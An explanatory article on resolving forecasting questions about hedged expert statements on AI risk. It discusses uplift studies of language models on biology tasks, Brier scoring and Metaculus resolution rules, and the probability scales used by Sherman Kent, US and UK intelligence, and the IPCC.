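# Using estimative probability language to resolve forecasting questions about hedged expert statements on AI risk

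## Why is a hedged expert statement hard to turn into a yes or no?

Experts use estimative language, such as "likely", "almost certainly" or "a remote chance", to state how probable a judgment is. Intelligence analysts, climate scientists and people who assess what advanced AI systems can do use it routinely. A hedged statement is an expert statement that stops short of a definite yes or no. For instance, in October 2026 Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service MI5, warned that AI could change the biological weapons threat, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). Someone who says "could" has not claimed that the change has happened or that it will.

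Forecasters put probabilities on future events, and somebody later has to decide whether each event happened. If the event is an expert finding and the experts hedge, the right decision may not be obvious.

### Questions, resolution and scores

A forecasting question is a question about the future with written rules for settling it. On Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, the usual form is "Will X happen by date Y?". Forecasters answer with a probability, which they can revise until the question closes. Resolution is the decision on how the question came out.

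The resolution authority is the body whose published statement settles the question. The resolver is the person, panel or program that reads the statement and applies the rules. On Metaculus, only administrators can resolve questions, except for some of the most important ones, which go to a named individual or group called a Resolution Council. For a question about the unemployment rate, the authority is a statistical office and the resolver is whoever looks up the figure. That resolver has little to decide, but one working from a paragraph of expert prose has to interpret it.

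Once a question resolves, forecasts on it can be scored. One common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where Yes counts as 1 and No as 0. Lower is better. A forecaster who said 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the question resolves Yes, and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it resolves No. For comparison, always forecasting 50% scores 0.25 on every question, and Metaculus gives 0.108 as the score of its community's combined forecasts on questions that resolved in 2021. So if the outcome depends on how a resolver reads one sentence, that reading can change a forecaster's score from excellent to terrible.

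Besides yes and no, Metaculus has two outcomes that produce no score. Administrators resolve a question as Ambiguous when the facts are too unclear to decide the answer, and they annul it when the facts are clear but the question's rules or assumptions have failed. Metaculus compares a question's rules to a legal contract. If two people read them diligently but understand the question differently, one is likely to get a poor score through no fault of their own. The forecasts are also less useful to everyone else, because the crowd's average mixes answers to different questions.

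### The parts of uplift

Many questions about AI and weapons depend on uplift, the extra ability an AI system gives an attacker beyond a stated baseline, such as internet search. Organisations use the term differently, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares four usages. The research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI as uplift. Britain's AI institute applies the term to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks in the real world. The AI company Anthropic has a similar focus, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but gives no method for measuring the gain. OpenAI seldom uses the word, and has used it to mean the difference between successive versions of a model, with no human in the comparison.

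A claim of uplift is therefore incomplete until it names the attacker, the task, the baseline and the state of the model's safeguards.

Attackers face different limits. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that lone actors mainly gain information and troubleshooting help, but are still limited by their expertise and by the physical work. Organised groups can pool skills and put information into practice. State programmes may gain proportionally less because they are already highly capable, though a small improvement for them could matter more.

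The choice of task can reverse the answer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for some. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with the internet alone. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put 153 novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks, with tasks that modelled rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the 77 people with AI and the internet, 4 completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). Both teams used models from around the middle of 2025, so a newer model might change the laboratory result. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a colleague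 (2026) reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that 2026 models gave more accurate advice.

Both trials used internet access as the baseline. The same system might show a large gain or none against a different baseline, such as last year's free model. The trials also differed on safeguards. Hong and colleagues used models without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so their trial measured what the model can contribute. Zhang and colleagues left safeguards in place and measured what an ordinary user can get out of the model. Even with safeguards, 89.6% of their participants reported little difficulty in getting the information they wanted.

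The findings vary widely because there are so many ways to set up a trial. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists human studies from 2023 onwards. A planning exercise with 15 red teams (people playing the attackers) found no significant uplift. OpenAI's trial with 100 participants found "at most mild uplift", and a trial of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 produced a ratio of 2.53.

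Even one good trial can be hard to reduce to a yes or no. In the laboratory study, the group with AI had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks, and the team's statistical model put the probability that AI helped people get further through the steps at 81% to 96%, depending on the task. Their pooled estimate was a 1.4-fold gain in success on a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have lowered success somewhat or more than doubled it. "May provide modest uplift" is a fair description of that evidence, while "provides uplift" and "provides no uplift" both overstate it. A forecasting question needs the same clean "yes/no" answer that policymakers demand, and a member of the research team, writing for the AI evaluation group METR (2026), observed that messy results like these are a poor fit for that demand.

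### One question and three findings

Consider this question: "Will a government AI institute report by 31 December 2027 that an AI model gives novices uplift towards a biological weapon?"

The statement specifies a deadline, a type of authority and a type of attacker, but not the baseline or the safeguards, and "towards a biological weapon" could cover anything from a written plan to a finished pathogen. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows why these details matter. It says that non-experts with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group using the internet alone. It also says that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help, but doesn't give the success rate of people who had no model.

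It is unclear whether the event in the question has already happened. A government institute has reported a significant gain for non-experts over a stated baseline, but a protocol is only a step towards making a virus, and the virus would still have to be made into a weapon. The rules also don't exclude reports from before the question opened. Metaculus had this problem with a question on whether Facebook would introduce a certain feature, which it resolved as Ambiguous because Facebook had introduced the feature before the question opened.

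Findings with numbers also need interpretation. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported an odds ratio of 4.7 as "almost five times more likely", but odds are not probabilities. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, their odds would be 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 1.175, which is a probability of 54%, or 2.7 times the original 20%.

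Suppose a question writer has fixed all of this and only the hedge remains. The institute tests a model and publishes one of three hypothetical findings.

Suppose a forecasting question requires an institute to report that a model gives uplift, and the institute writes, "The model is likely to provide novices with uplift towards a biological weapon." One resolver chooses No because the institute has reported only a probability. Another chooses Yes because scientific bodies rarely call anything of this kind certain, so it would be strange to ask a question that only certainty could satisfy. The second reading seems closer to what most forecasters would have assumed, but the question's text doesn't rule out the first.

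*The model may provide novices with uplift towards a biological weapon.* Here the case for No is stronger, because the sentence states only a possibility and could be written about almost any capable model. But a resolver can defend a Yes by giving weight to the context, since the institute tested this particular model and then chose to publish a warning.

Few resolvers would take "uplift to novices cannot be ruled out" for a plain Yes, although one might if the institute went on to recommend the safeguards it reserves for dangerous models. Resolvers are more likely to disagree over whether the answer is No or Ambiguous. The institute did not report uplift, which favours No. But it also declined to say that uplift was absent, so a resolver who thinks the question is about the model's abilities may decide that the facts are unclear and choose Ambiguous. A forecaster who said 10% would get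 an excellent score of 0.01 if the question resolved No, but no score if it resolved Ambiguous.

Question writers can prevent many of these disputes by listing in the rules which phrases count for which outcome, but they first have to decide what the question is about.

### World, judgment and wording

The example question could be about the world (whether some model gives novices uplift), the authority's judgment (what the institute's experts believe after their tests), or the authority's wording (the sentence the institute publishes).

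For a question about the world, a forecaster has to predict what models will be able to do and what people will manage to do with them. The institute's assessment is only one way to measure this, and a resolver could use a better one. For a question about judgment, the forecaster must also predict whether the institute will test the right model in time and how much evidence it will take to persuade its experts. For a question about wording, the forecaster must also predict how house style, legal review, diplomatic caution, secrecy, and the publication date will affect the published statement.

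The gap between these forecasts can be large. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a model will give novices real uplift by the deadline. If it does, she thinks there is a 50% chance that the institute tests it and becomes convinced. If the institute is convinced, she thinks there is a 30% chance that it says so plainly before 2028. Ignoring the chance that the institute reports uplift where there is none, she should forecast 60% that the model gives real uplift, 30% that the institute is convinced of it, and 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 9% that the institute says so plainly. She gets the best Brier score, on average, by stating the probability that the question will resolve Yes, so she needs to know which of these three events the resolver will use.

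An expert body's judgment is also hard to recover from its wording, even when nobody disputes the facts. Gregory Treverton was vice chair in the mid-1990s, and later chair, of the National Intelligence Council, which produces joint assessments for the US intelligence agencies. In *Writing Intelligible Intelligence*, Treverton (2019) recalls reading an analysis of a country's election, not produced by the council, after the vote had taken place. The analysis was so hedged that, even knowing who had won, he could not find a judgment definite enough to call right or wrong. When he later oversaw the council's public survey of long-term trends, he asked the writers to drop "probably" altogether because he wanted any mistakes to be visible.

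Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* advises against questions that depend on a person or group saying particular words. People under pressure to make a statement tend to use vague or softened language, which often leads to a bitter argument over the resolution. Metaculus also assumes that a question is about the true answer unless its author stresses otherwise. In the checklist's examples, whether 2021 will be the hottest year on record according to NASA is a question about the temperature, while when the World Health Organization will announce the end of the COVID-19 pandemic is a question about the organisation's behaviour.

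One of the checklist's examples of a poor question comes from Metaculus, where forecasting began in May 2021 on *Will any body of the US federal government conclude that COVID-19 originated* (2021) in a laboratory in Hubei, with a deadline of June 2022. The 205 forecasters gave it a 37% chance, but it resolved as Ambiguous in December 2021, so none of them received a score. The difficulty with "conclude" arose again in January 2025, when the CIA stated that the virus most likely came from a laboratory, but with "low confidence", as Fortune (2025) reported. Such a rating describes how good the evidence is, not how probable the event is. If the CIA had made this statement before the deadline, a resolver would have had to decide whether an agency can "conclude" something in which it has low confidence.

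A related Metaculus question, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020), had clearer wording. It required the agencies to say that a laboratory origin was "more likely than not", which sets a threshold of 50%. It resolved No without difficulty, but that is weak evidence for the wording, because the 588 forecasters had put the chance at only 1% and the case may never have been close. Still, the phrase gave a resolver a threshold to check, which "conclude" did not. The checklist likewise makes an exception for terms that are formal or well defined. "Likely" can qualify if the authority has published a scale that ties the word to a range of probabilities and kept to that scale when writing the finding.

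## How do Sherman Kent, US intelligence and the IPCC tie words to probabilities?

A likelihood term is a word or phrase that has a range of probabilities, called its probability band, on a published scale. In US intelligence, for example, "likely" has a band of 55–80%. American analysts began working on such scales in the early 1950s, after some of them found they had all approved a sentence without agreeing on what it meant.

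### The estimate on Yugoslavia

In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies issued a joint assessment of whether the Soviet Union's allies would invade Yugoslavia that year. National Intelligence Estimate 29-51 said that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility". About twenty specialists worked on the draft, the CIA's Board of National Estimates reviewed it, and a committee of the agencies approved the final text.

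A few days after the estimate appeared, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board, what odds "serious possibility" stood for. Kent recounted the exchange in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*. He said that he personally put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the chairman, who, like his staff, had taken the phrase to mean something much lower. Kent then asked the other members of the board, and their answers were spread between about 20 to 80 and 80 to 20.

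One member put the odds at four to one against an attack and another at four to one in favour, yet both had agreed to the same sentence. Readers couldn't have worked out the board's probability from the text, because its members hadn't agreed on one. The estimate was the twenty-ninth in its series, and Kent wondered whether the board had spent months settling the wording without agreeing on what would happen.

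### Kent's odds table

Kent and a fellow board member, the lawyer Max Foster, first tried to build a scale from 11 phrases that seemed to express 11 degrees of probability, and gave odds to each. They soon dropped this version because the intelligence was rarely good enough to support such fine distinctions, and readers couldn't have inferred them from the words. They then started with the numbers and kept only five steps between impossibility and certainty.

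| Term | Kent's figure | Resulting band |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 | 2–12% |

Kent's bands leave some probabilities without a term. A 15% chance is too high for "almost certainly not", which stops at 12%, and too low for "probably not", which starts at 20%. There is a smaller gap between 60% and 63%, while 40% and 87% each belong to two terms. Kent gave all his margins as approximate, so he can't have meant the edges to be exact, but the gap from 12% to 20% is too wide to dismiss as rounding.

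The table is also lopsided. Kent put "probable" at 75%, which implies 25% for "probably not", but he put that term at 30%. He listed "unlikely" as a synonym for "probably not", yet in a note to readers below the table he explained it as odds of three to one against, or a chance of about one in four. Both 25% and 30% fall inside the same band, so the mismatch wouldn't change which term an analyst chose, but it would matter to anyone converting the word back into a single number.

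Kent also noticed that when something important and dangerous has a 30% chance of being true, an analyst who follows the table will call it "improbable", and the reader may dismiss it. He thought such cases needed a few more words than the table supplied.

Kent accepted several synonyms for each step on his scale: "likely" and "we believe" for "probable", "we doubt" for "probably not", and "highly likely" for "almost certain". Some of these can appear together, as in "we believe it likely that...". If each carried odds of 75%, the combined odds would be 0.75 × 0.75 = 56%, barely better than even. Kent thought writers almost never meant this and added "we believe" out of modesty, so he proposed counting only "likely". He left "possible", "may" and "could" out of his table and reserved them for events whose odds an analyst could not estimate.

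Other specialists used the same words on different scales. For people who interpreted aerial photographs, "probable" meant that the evidence for one explanation was strong and the alternatives looked quite doubtful, which Kent equated with his "almost certain". A research project on military units used "firm" for a certainty of 90–95%, so its other terms stood for lower probabilities, and its "highly probable" matched Kent's "probable". Some of Kent's colleagues objected to the idea of fixed odds, and he gave up hope of having the table printed in every estimate.

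### The US directive

The US intelligence agencies now have an official scale. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them, set it out in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (2015). The scale has seven probability bands and two sets of terms for them.

| Probability band | "Likely" terms | "Probable" terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
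| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

Analysts who express a probability in words must use one of the two sets. ODNI strongly encourages them not to mix the sets, since a reader who sees "likely" in one paragraph and "probable" in the next may think they mean different probabilities. A document that does mix them must include a disclaimer that corresponding terms express the same probability.

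Unlike Kent's scale, this one has no gaps between 1% and 99%, and it is symmetrical, so an event that is "unlikely" to happen is "likely" not to happen. But neighbouring bands share their endpoints. A 20% chance is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely", and a 55% chance is both a "roughly even chance" and "likely". An analyst can choose either term, but the overlap is awkward for a forecasting question that resolves Yes at "55% or more", because the band for "roughly even chance" ends at exactly 55%. The question would work better if it listed the terms that count as Yes.

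ODNI has amended the directive since 2015 to reorganise the office that hears analysts' complaints and to require annual training. Neither amendment was presented as a change to the scale. The Federation of American Scientists' list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still gives the January 2015 version and shows no revision to the bands in 2025 or 2026. This is weak evidence that the bands are unchanged, because the list also omits the known amendments.

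Analysts may not follow the scale closely. A practitioner who has written and edited thousands of assessments says in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, that only a tiny percentage of them used the ICD 203 framework, and that analysts often write "likely" or "unlikely" without giving percentages. The same writer uses "quite unlikely" to mean less than 30%, a term and a range that don't appear in the directive. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that a resolver shouldn't assume every "likely" in an intelligence report was a considered choice of 55–80%.

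### The British yardstick

British intelligence analysts use a similar scale, the Probability Yardstick, issued by the government's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment. It also has seven steps, with approximate probabilities.

| Term | Probability band |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
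| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

The yardstick has a gap of five percentage points between neighbouring bands, so no probability belongs to two terms. But an analyst who thinks an event has a 78% chance has no term for it and must round down to "likely" or up to "highly likely". A reader who sees "likely" therefore can't be sure the analyst's figure was below 75%.

"Realistic possibility" is close to the phrase that caused the trouble in 1951. On the yardstick it means a little less likely than not, but readers who don't know the scale can't guess this, and some might take it to mean 10%.

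### The IPCC's nested bands

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Since its third assessment, it has given the hundreds of scientists who write its reports guidance on how to express uncertainty. Since the fifth assessment, they have used the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* by Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010).

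| Term | Probability band |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors can also use three additional terms where appropriate: "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%).

In the intelligence scales, each band ends where the next begins or just short of it. Most of the IPCC's bands extend to 0% or 100%, so the narrower ones are nested inside the wider ones. An event with a 95% chance is "extremely likely", but also "very likely", "likely" and "more likely than not". Calling it "likely" would therefore be correct in an IPCC report but wrong in a US intelligence assessment.

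In practice, an IPCC "likely" often suggests a probability below 90%, because Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors to choose the most informative wording, and someone who believed in a 95% chance could write "very likely". This is only an inference, since authors who distrust the models behind a figure sometimes choose a weaker term on purpose. If a set of climate models gives a result a 95% chance but the authors suspect that the models share a flaw, they may write "likely", which the nested bands allow.

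The guidance adds that the boundaries can be "fuzzy", so 66% isn't a sharp threshold. It also tells authors to use "about as likely as not" only when they have estimated a probability near the middle, not when they don't know.

### A 60% event on four scales

Suppose four groups of experts each judge that an event has a 60% chance of happening. They would describe that probability differently.

| Scale | Term for a 60% event | Band for "likely" |
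|---|---|---|
| Kent's table | Chances about even | 63–87% |
| ICD 203 | Likely, or probable | 55–80% |
| UK yardstick | Likely, or probable | 55–75% |
| IPCC | About as likely as not, or more likely than not | 66–100% |

American and British analysts would call an event with a 60% probability "likely". IPCC authors would not, because 60% is below their threshold for that word. They could instead choose between a term that sounds neutral and one that sounds mildly positive. In Kent's table, 60% is at the top of the range for "chances about even", for which he also allowed "chances a little better" than even.

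The last column shows what a reader can infer from a word without knowing which scale the writer used. For "likely", the reader can infer only that the probability is between 55% and 100%. Only probabilities from 66% to 75% count as "likely" on all four scales. So if a question resolves Yes when an authority calls something "likely", the threshold is 55% for a US intelligence agency and 66% for the IPCC.

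If a question requires the exact word "likely" and a US agency writes "very likely", a resolver who reads the question literally could choose No, even though the agency expressed a higher probability than the question required. That reading is harder to defend on the IPCC's scale, where anything "very likely" is also "likely".

### Likelihood and confidence

A confidence level is a rating of how good the evidence behind a judgment is. If you had tossed a coin ten thousand times and half the tosses came up heads, you might give the next toss a 50% chance of landing heads, with high confidence. You might also give 50% for a bent coin that nobody has ever tossed, but with low confidence. Ten tosses of the bent coin could change your estimate, while ten more tosses of the first coin would hardly matter.

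ODNI also distinguishes the likelihood of an event from confidence in the judgment, which depends on the basis for that judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources and the analysts' understanding of the topic. To stop readers from confusing the two, ICD 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. An analyst may write, "The group will probably attempt an attack. We have low confidence in this judgment," but not, "We have low confidence that the group will probably attempt an attack", which a reader could take to mean that an attack is improbable.

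Likelihood and confidence are not fully independent. An internal paper released by ODNI (2024), with information up to April 2019, illustrates this with a fictional country, Sylvania. According to the paper, an analyst can plausibly write with moderate confidence that Sylvania "probably will invade" its neighbour, but it makes no sense to write with low confidence that it "almost certainly will invade", because a probability near 100% needs strong support. An analyst with poor evidence should usually move the estimate towards the middle of the scale, so poor evidence can affect both ratings.

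### How US agencies define confidence

The ODNI paper traces the spread of confidence levels to the intelligence failure over Iraq. Analysts had seldom used them before an October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, which included several without explaining them and was badly wrong. In 2004 Congress required regular checks on whether intelligence reports properly expressed uncertainty or confidence. In 2007 the first version of ICD 203 required analysts to state their level of confidence, but it did not define the levels, so the agencies wrote their own definitions.

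Most agencies settled on three confidence levels: high, moderate (or medium) and low. All put the most weight on the quality of the sources when choosing a level, but some also considered how many assumptions the analysts had made, how difficult the question was, or whether an adversary might be deceiving them. Two agencies that had the same evidence and interpreted it the same way could therefore report different confidence levels.

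Policymakers were confused as well, especially when a likelihood and a confidence level appeared together. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, required separate statements for the two in the President's Daily Brief and National Intelligence Council products. ODNI extended the rule to all agencies in 2015, but according to the paper the confusion continued, and agencies were still revising their guidance in December 2018. Analysts also appeared to choose "moderate" confidence by default in most reports. The paper leaves open whether agencies should improve confidence levels, replace them or leave them alone.

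A resolver can't convert a confidence rating into a probability. The CIA had "low confidence" in its judgment on the origin of COVID-19, but that did not reduce "most likely" to a probability below 50%. Another agency might also report "low confidence" because of different faults in the evidence.

### Evidence and agreement at the IPCC

The IPCC builds its confidence levels more explicitly. Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors to rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and to rate the agreement on the finding as low, medium or high. This gives nine combinations. Confidence increases as the evidence becomes more robust and agreement rises, and authors express it on five levels from "very low" to "very high".

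The grid leaves authors some choice of confidence level. With medium evidence and high agreement, for example, they might reasonably choose medium or high confidence. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, they should report the evidence and agreement ratings without a confidence level. They should use "low" and "very low" confidence only for findings of major concern, and explain why they are presenting those findings.

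The IPCC's guidance for its fifth assessment states that confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically". In the fourth assessment, published in 2007, "high confidence" had meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. According to *Annex A*, the IPCC's comparison of the old and new guidance, the fifth assessment kept the words but dropped the numbers, so "high confidence" has no number in a 2013 report. An outside review in 2010 had recommended that authors stop using the confidence scale to give subjective probabilities to vaguely defined outcomes.

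The guidance also limits how precise a finding may be. Its six criteria, labelled A to F, allow more precise findings as authors learn more.

| What the authors can determine | What they should state |
|---|---|
| A. Little: the quantity is ambiguous or poorly understood | Ratings for evidence and agreement only |
| B. The direction of a change but not its size | A confidence level, if possible |
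| C. The order of magnitude | A confidence level, if possible |
| D. A range | A likelihood term or probability for the range, if possible; otherwise a confidence level |
| E. The probability of an event or outcome | A likelihood term or probability |
| F. A full probability distribution | The distribution, or a set of its percentiles |

Under E and F, confidence should be "high" or "very high", and authors don't have to mention it. A likelihood term without a stated confidence level in an IPCC report therefore implies that the evidence is good. US intelligence has no such convention, so readers can't tell from "likely" alone how good an agency's evidence was.

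Hong and colleagues calculated probabilities of 81% to 96% that AI had helped in their laboratory trial. On the IPCC scale, these range from "likely" to "extremely likely". But anyone following the IPCC guidance would have to decide whether a single trial, with models from 2025, justified high confidence. If it didn't, they would probably report a confidence level without a likelihood term, despite the calculated probability.

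IPCC authors often seem to use confidence levels rather than likelihood terms. In the policymakers' summaries of three special reports from 2018 and 2019, confidence levels made up 79%, 94% and 98% of the uncertainty terms. A forecaster looking for "likely" in one of those summaries would often have found "high confidence" instead, and the guidance gives no way to convert that into a percentage.

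### How IPCC authors read their own scale

IPCC authors don't all understand the two scales the same way. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) describes interviews in which some authors treated confidence levels and likelihood terms as interchangeable. On this view, "very likely" and "very high confidence" express about the same degree of belief, and authors use the first when they have numbers and the second when they don't. Other authors used likelihood terms for the results of a model or statistical analysis, and confidence levels for their own judgment of whether to believe those results.

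Whether the likelihood and confidence scales are interchangeable or separate can change what a finding means. The IPCC's 2019 report on the oceans and ice stated that Arctic sea ice had "very likely" decreased in every month of the year between 1979 and 2018. If the scales are interchangeable, the authors were at least 90% sure of the decrease. If they are separate, an analysis of the data gave a probability of at least 90%, and readers need a confidence level to know how much the authors trusted that analysis. In one round of interviews with 14 authors and IPCC officials, most leaned towards keeping the scales separate, but they disagreed on whether a likelihood term needed a confidence level beside it. One thought that using both would mostly confuse people.

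The interviews also showed that authors sometimes write "likely" in its everyday sense, without meaning to invoke the scale. In the 2019 report on land, one chapter stated that large shifts in land use "will likely be necessary", with no italics and no sign of a calculated probability. Another problem is that authors may avoid the word even when it expresses their judgment. One author said they wanted to sum up the evidence with "likely" but had to write "it is expected that" instead.

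In 2018, Kause and colleagues asked scientists working on IPCC reports to give a probability range for "likely" and "very unlikely", each combined with high or medium confidence. They counted a range as accurate if it fell entirely inside the IPCC's official band for that term.

| Phrase | Ranges inside the official band |
|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
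| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

These figures are low for people who write the reports, but the test was strict. The band for "likely" runs from 66% to 100%, so any range that started below 66% failed, even "60–80%". Half of the answers for "likely, high confidence" started below 66%, as did more than four in five for "likely, medium confidence".

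When confidence was medium, the experts moved both ends of their ranges towards 50%, as they would if they were treating confidence as part of the probability, which is against the guidance. A resolver who reads "likely (medium confidence)" as at least 66% follows the official scale, but many of the scientists who write such phrases would have allowed for a lower figure.

In the survey, 87% of the physical scientists said they were familiar or very familiar with the guidance, compared with 64% of the social scientists and 64% of the engineers. About half of the social scientists and engineers said they followed it always or very frequently, compared with 81% of the physical scientists. The survey was voluntary and many people skipped questions, so the exact percentages may not hold for IPCC authors as a whole.

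### A proposed repair

One proposal would keep both the confidence scale and the probability scale, but apply the confidence level to the probability range instead of to the event. Authors would then rate how well the evidence supports a statement such as "the probability is between 0% and 10%".

The proposal responded to a puzzle in the IPCC's 2013 report, which estimated how much the world would eventually warm if carbon dioxide in the air doubled. The report described warming between 1.5°C and 4.5°C as "likely", with high confidence, and warming above 6°C as "very unlikely", but with only medium confidence.

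If there is at least a 66% chance that the warming is between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, there is at most a 34% chance that it is outside that range, and so at most a 34% chance that it is above 6°C. The authors had high confidence in the first claim, so it seems that they should also have high confidence in the last, which follows from it. Yet they assigned medium confidence to warming above 6°C. If every event has just one confidence level, these findings appear to conflict.

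The clash disappears once confidence applies to the probability band. The authors can have high confidence that the chance of more than 6°C is below 34%, and medium confidence that it is below 10%. The narrower claim is more informative and needs better evidence. With the same evidence, authors can always gain confidence by widening the band.

The mathematics behind this assigns each confidence level a set of probability distributions. The band for an event runs from the lowest to the highest probability that any distribution in the set gives it. The set for high confidence contains every distribution in the set for medium confidence and may contain more, so its bands are at least as wide. A group of findings is consistent if some collection of nested sets could produce all of them. Authors could check their findings for consistency before publishing, and readers could work out what the findings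 imply about events they don't cover.

Kause and colleagues see their survey as in tension with this idea, because their experts gave wider ranges for medium confidence than for high confidence. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because an expert who is told that "likely" has only medium confidence may widen the range until she feels more confident in it, which is the trade the proposal describes. The researchers did not ask the experts why they chose their ranges, so the survey can't show whether this happened.

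### Guidance for the seventh assessment

The IPCC kept its 2010 guidance unchanged for the sixth assessment, partly for consistency with the fifth. The same guidance appears to apply to the seventh, which began recently. IPCC's *Background material* (2026), written for a February workshop, cites it as the basis for the confidence levels in IPCC findings. The IPCC has not endorsed that paper, so it is evidence of current practice, not of a formal decision.

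The IPCC's approach could still change. The workshop aimed partly to recommend how systematic reviews could strengthen the IPCC's methods, including its assessments of uncertainty. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* (Miersch, Lamb and colleagues, 2026) proposes an updated framework for studies of how past climate policies have performed. The framework would base confidence levels on systematic reviews of these studies, so that readers could trace each level back to the evidence. Michael Mastrandrea, lead author of the 2010 guidance, is a co-author.

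## What do "may" and "cannot be ruled out" say about probability?

A resolver can look up the probability band for "likely" in a US intelligence report, but neither the US scale nor the IPCC's has a band for "may" or "cannot be ruled out". The omission matters more in the US because analysts there must choose from the directive's two sets of terms when they express a probability in words. An analyst who writes "may" has therefore either departed from the directive or not stated a probability. ODNI also tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong, so they shouldn't use "may" to avoid a hard estimate.

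Expert bodies often use these words. In *Comparative review of risk terminology*, a study commissioned by the European Commission, Hart, Roelofs and colleagues (2007) examined the conclusions of 100 opinions from EU committees on consumer products, medicines, health and the environment. The conclusions expressed uncertainty in many different ways, most commonly with "may", and very few quantified it. A European Commission presentation of the same review (2011) also lists "cannot be excluded", along with "could", "might" and "perhaps".

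Intelligence analysts, climate scientists and food-safety assessors have each tried to give such phrases a fixed meaning or to avoid them, but their definitions differ.

### Kent's rule for "possible"

Kent imagined an officer giving a briefing on photographs of a foreign airfield. The officer can state the length of the runway as a fact, and he can say that the airfield is "almost certainly" military because every aircraft on it is military. But he has almost no evidence on whether the country will lengthen the runway, and its leaders may not have decided. He can call an extension "possible", meaning only that it is neither certain nor impossible.

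Kent wrote that in a race with ten horses, it is possible that any of them will win, even the one with three legs. "Possible" is as true of that horse as of the favourite, so a gambler can't learn the odds from it. The word is wasted there, because anyone can see that a three-legged horse is overwhelmingly unlikely to win. Analysts of secretive governments often have no such visible evidence. Kent wanted to keep "possible" for important matters whose odds nobody can estimate, so that readers would know to plan for the event without knowing how probable it was. He warned that this would fail if analysts also used the word for trivial matters.

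Kent's first rule was that writers must never modify "possible". "Serious possibility", the phrase in the Yugoslavia estimate, suggests odds without stating them. Analysts have no basis for adding "serious" unless they have enough evidence to estimate the odds, in which case they should use a likelihood term instead. Kent applied the same rule to words used in place of "possible" ("conceivable", "could", "may", "might" and "perhaps"), so he also forbade "might well" and "just could".

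Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", wanted to keep phrases such as "may well". They argued that these give a rough sense of the odds when "probably" would claim too much. Kent thought such phrases let a writer hint at a judgment without stating it. But he conceded, with regret, that many readers take in only the general sense of a text and will miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer expresses it.

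Kent also objected to double hedges such as "it might be possible for them to..." and told analysts to write "it is possible" instead. Unlike "we believe it likely", "might be possible" contains no odds to multiply, so a resolver shouldn't treat the second hedge as evidence of a lower probability.

"Could" is also ambiguous because it can describe an ability. "The Soviets could develop this radar" can mean that they are able to develop it, even if there is no evidence that they are doing so. Kent considered this meaning close to "possible" but not identical. Similarly, "The model could give novices a working protocol" might mean that testers have observed this ability, or that nobody knows whether the model has it. Only the first meaning could settle a question about what the model can do.

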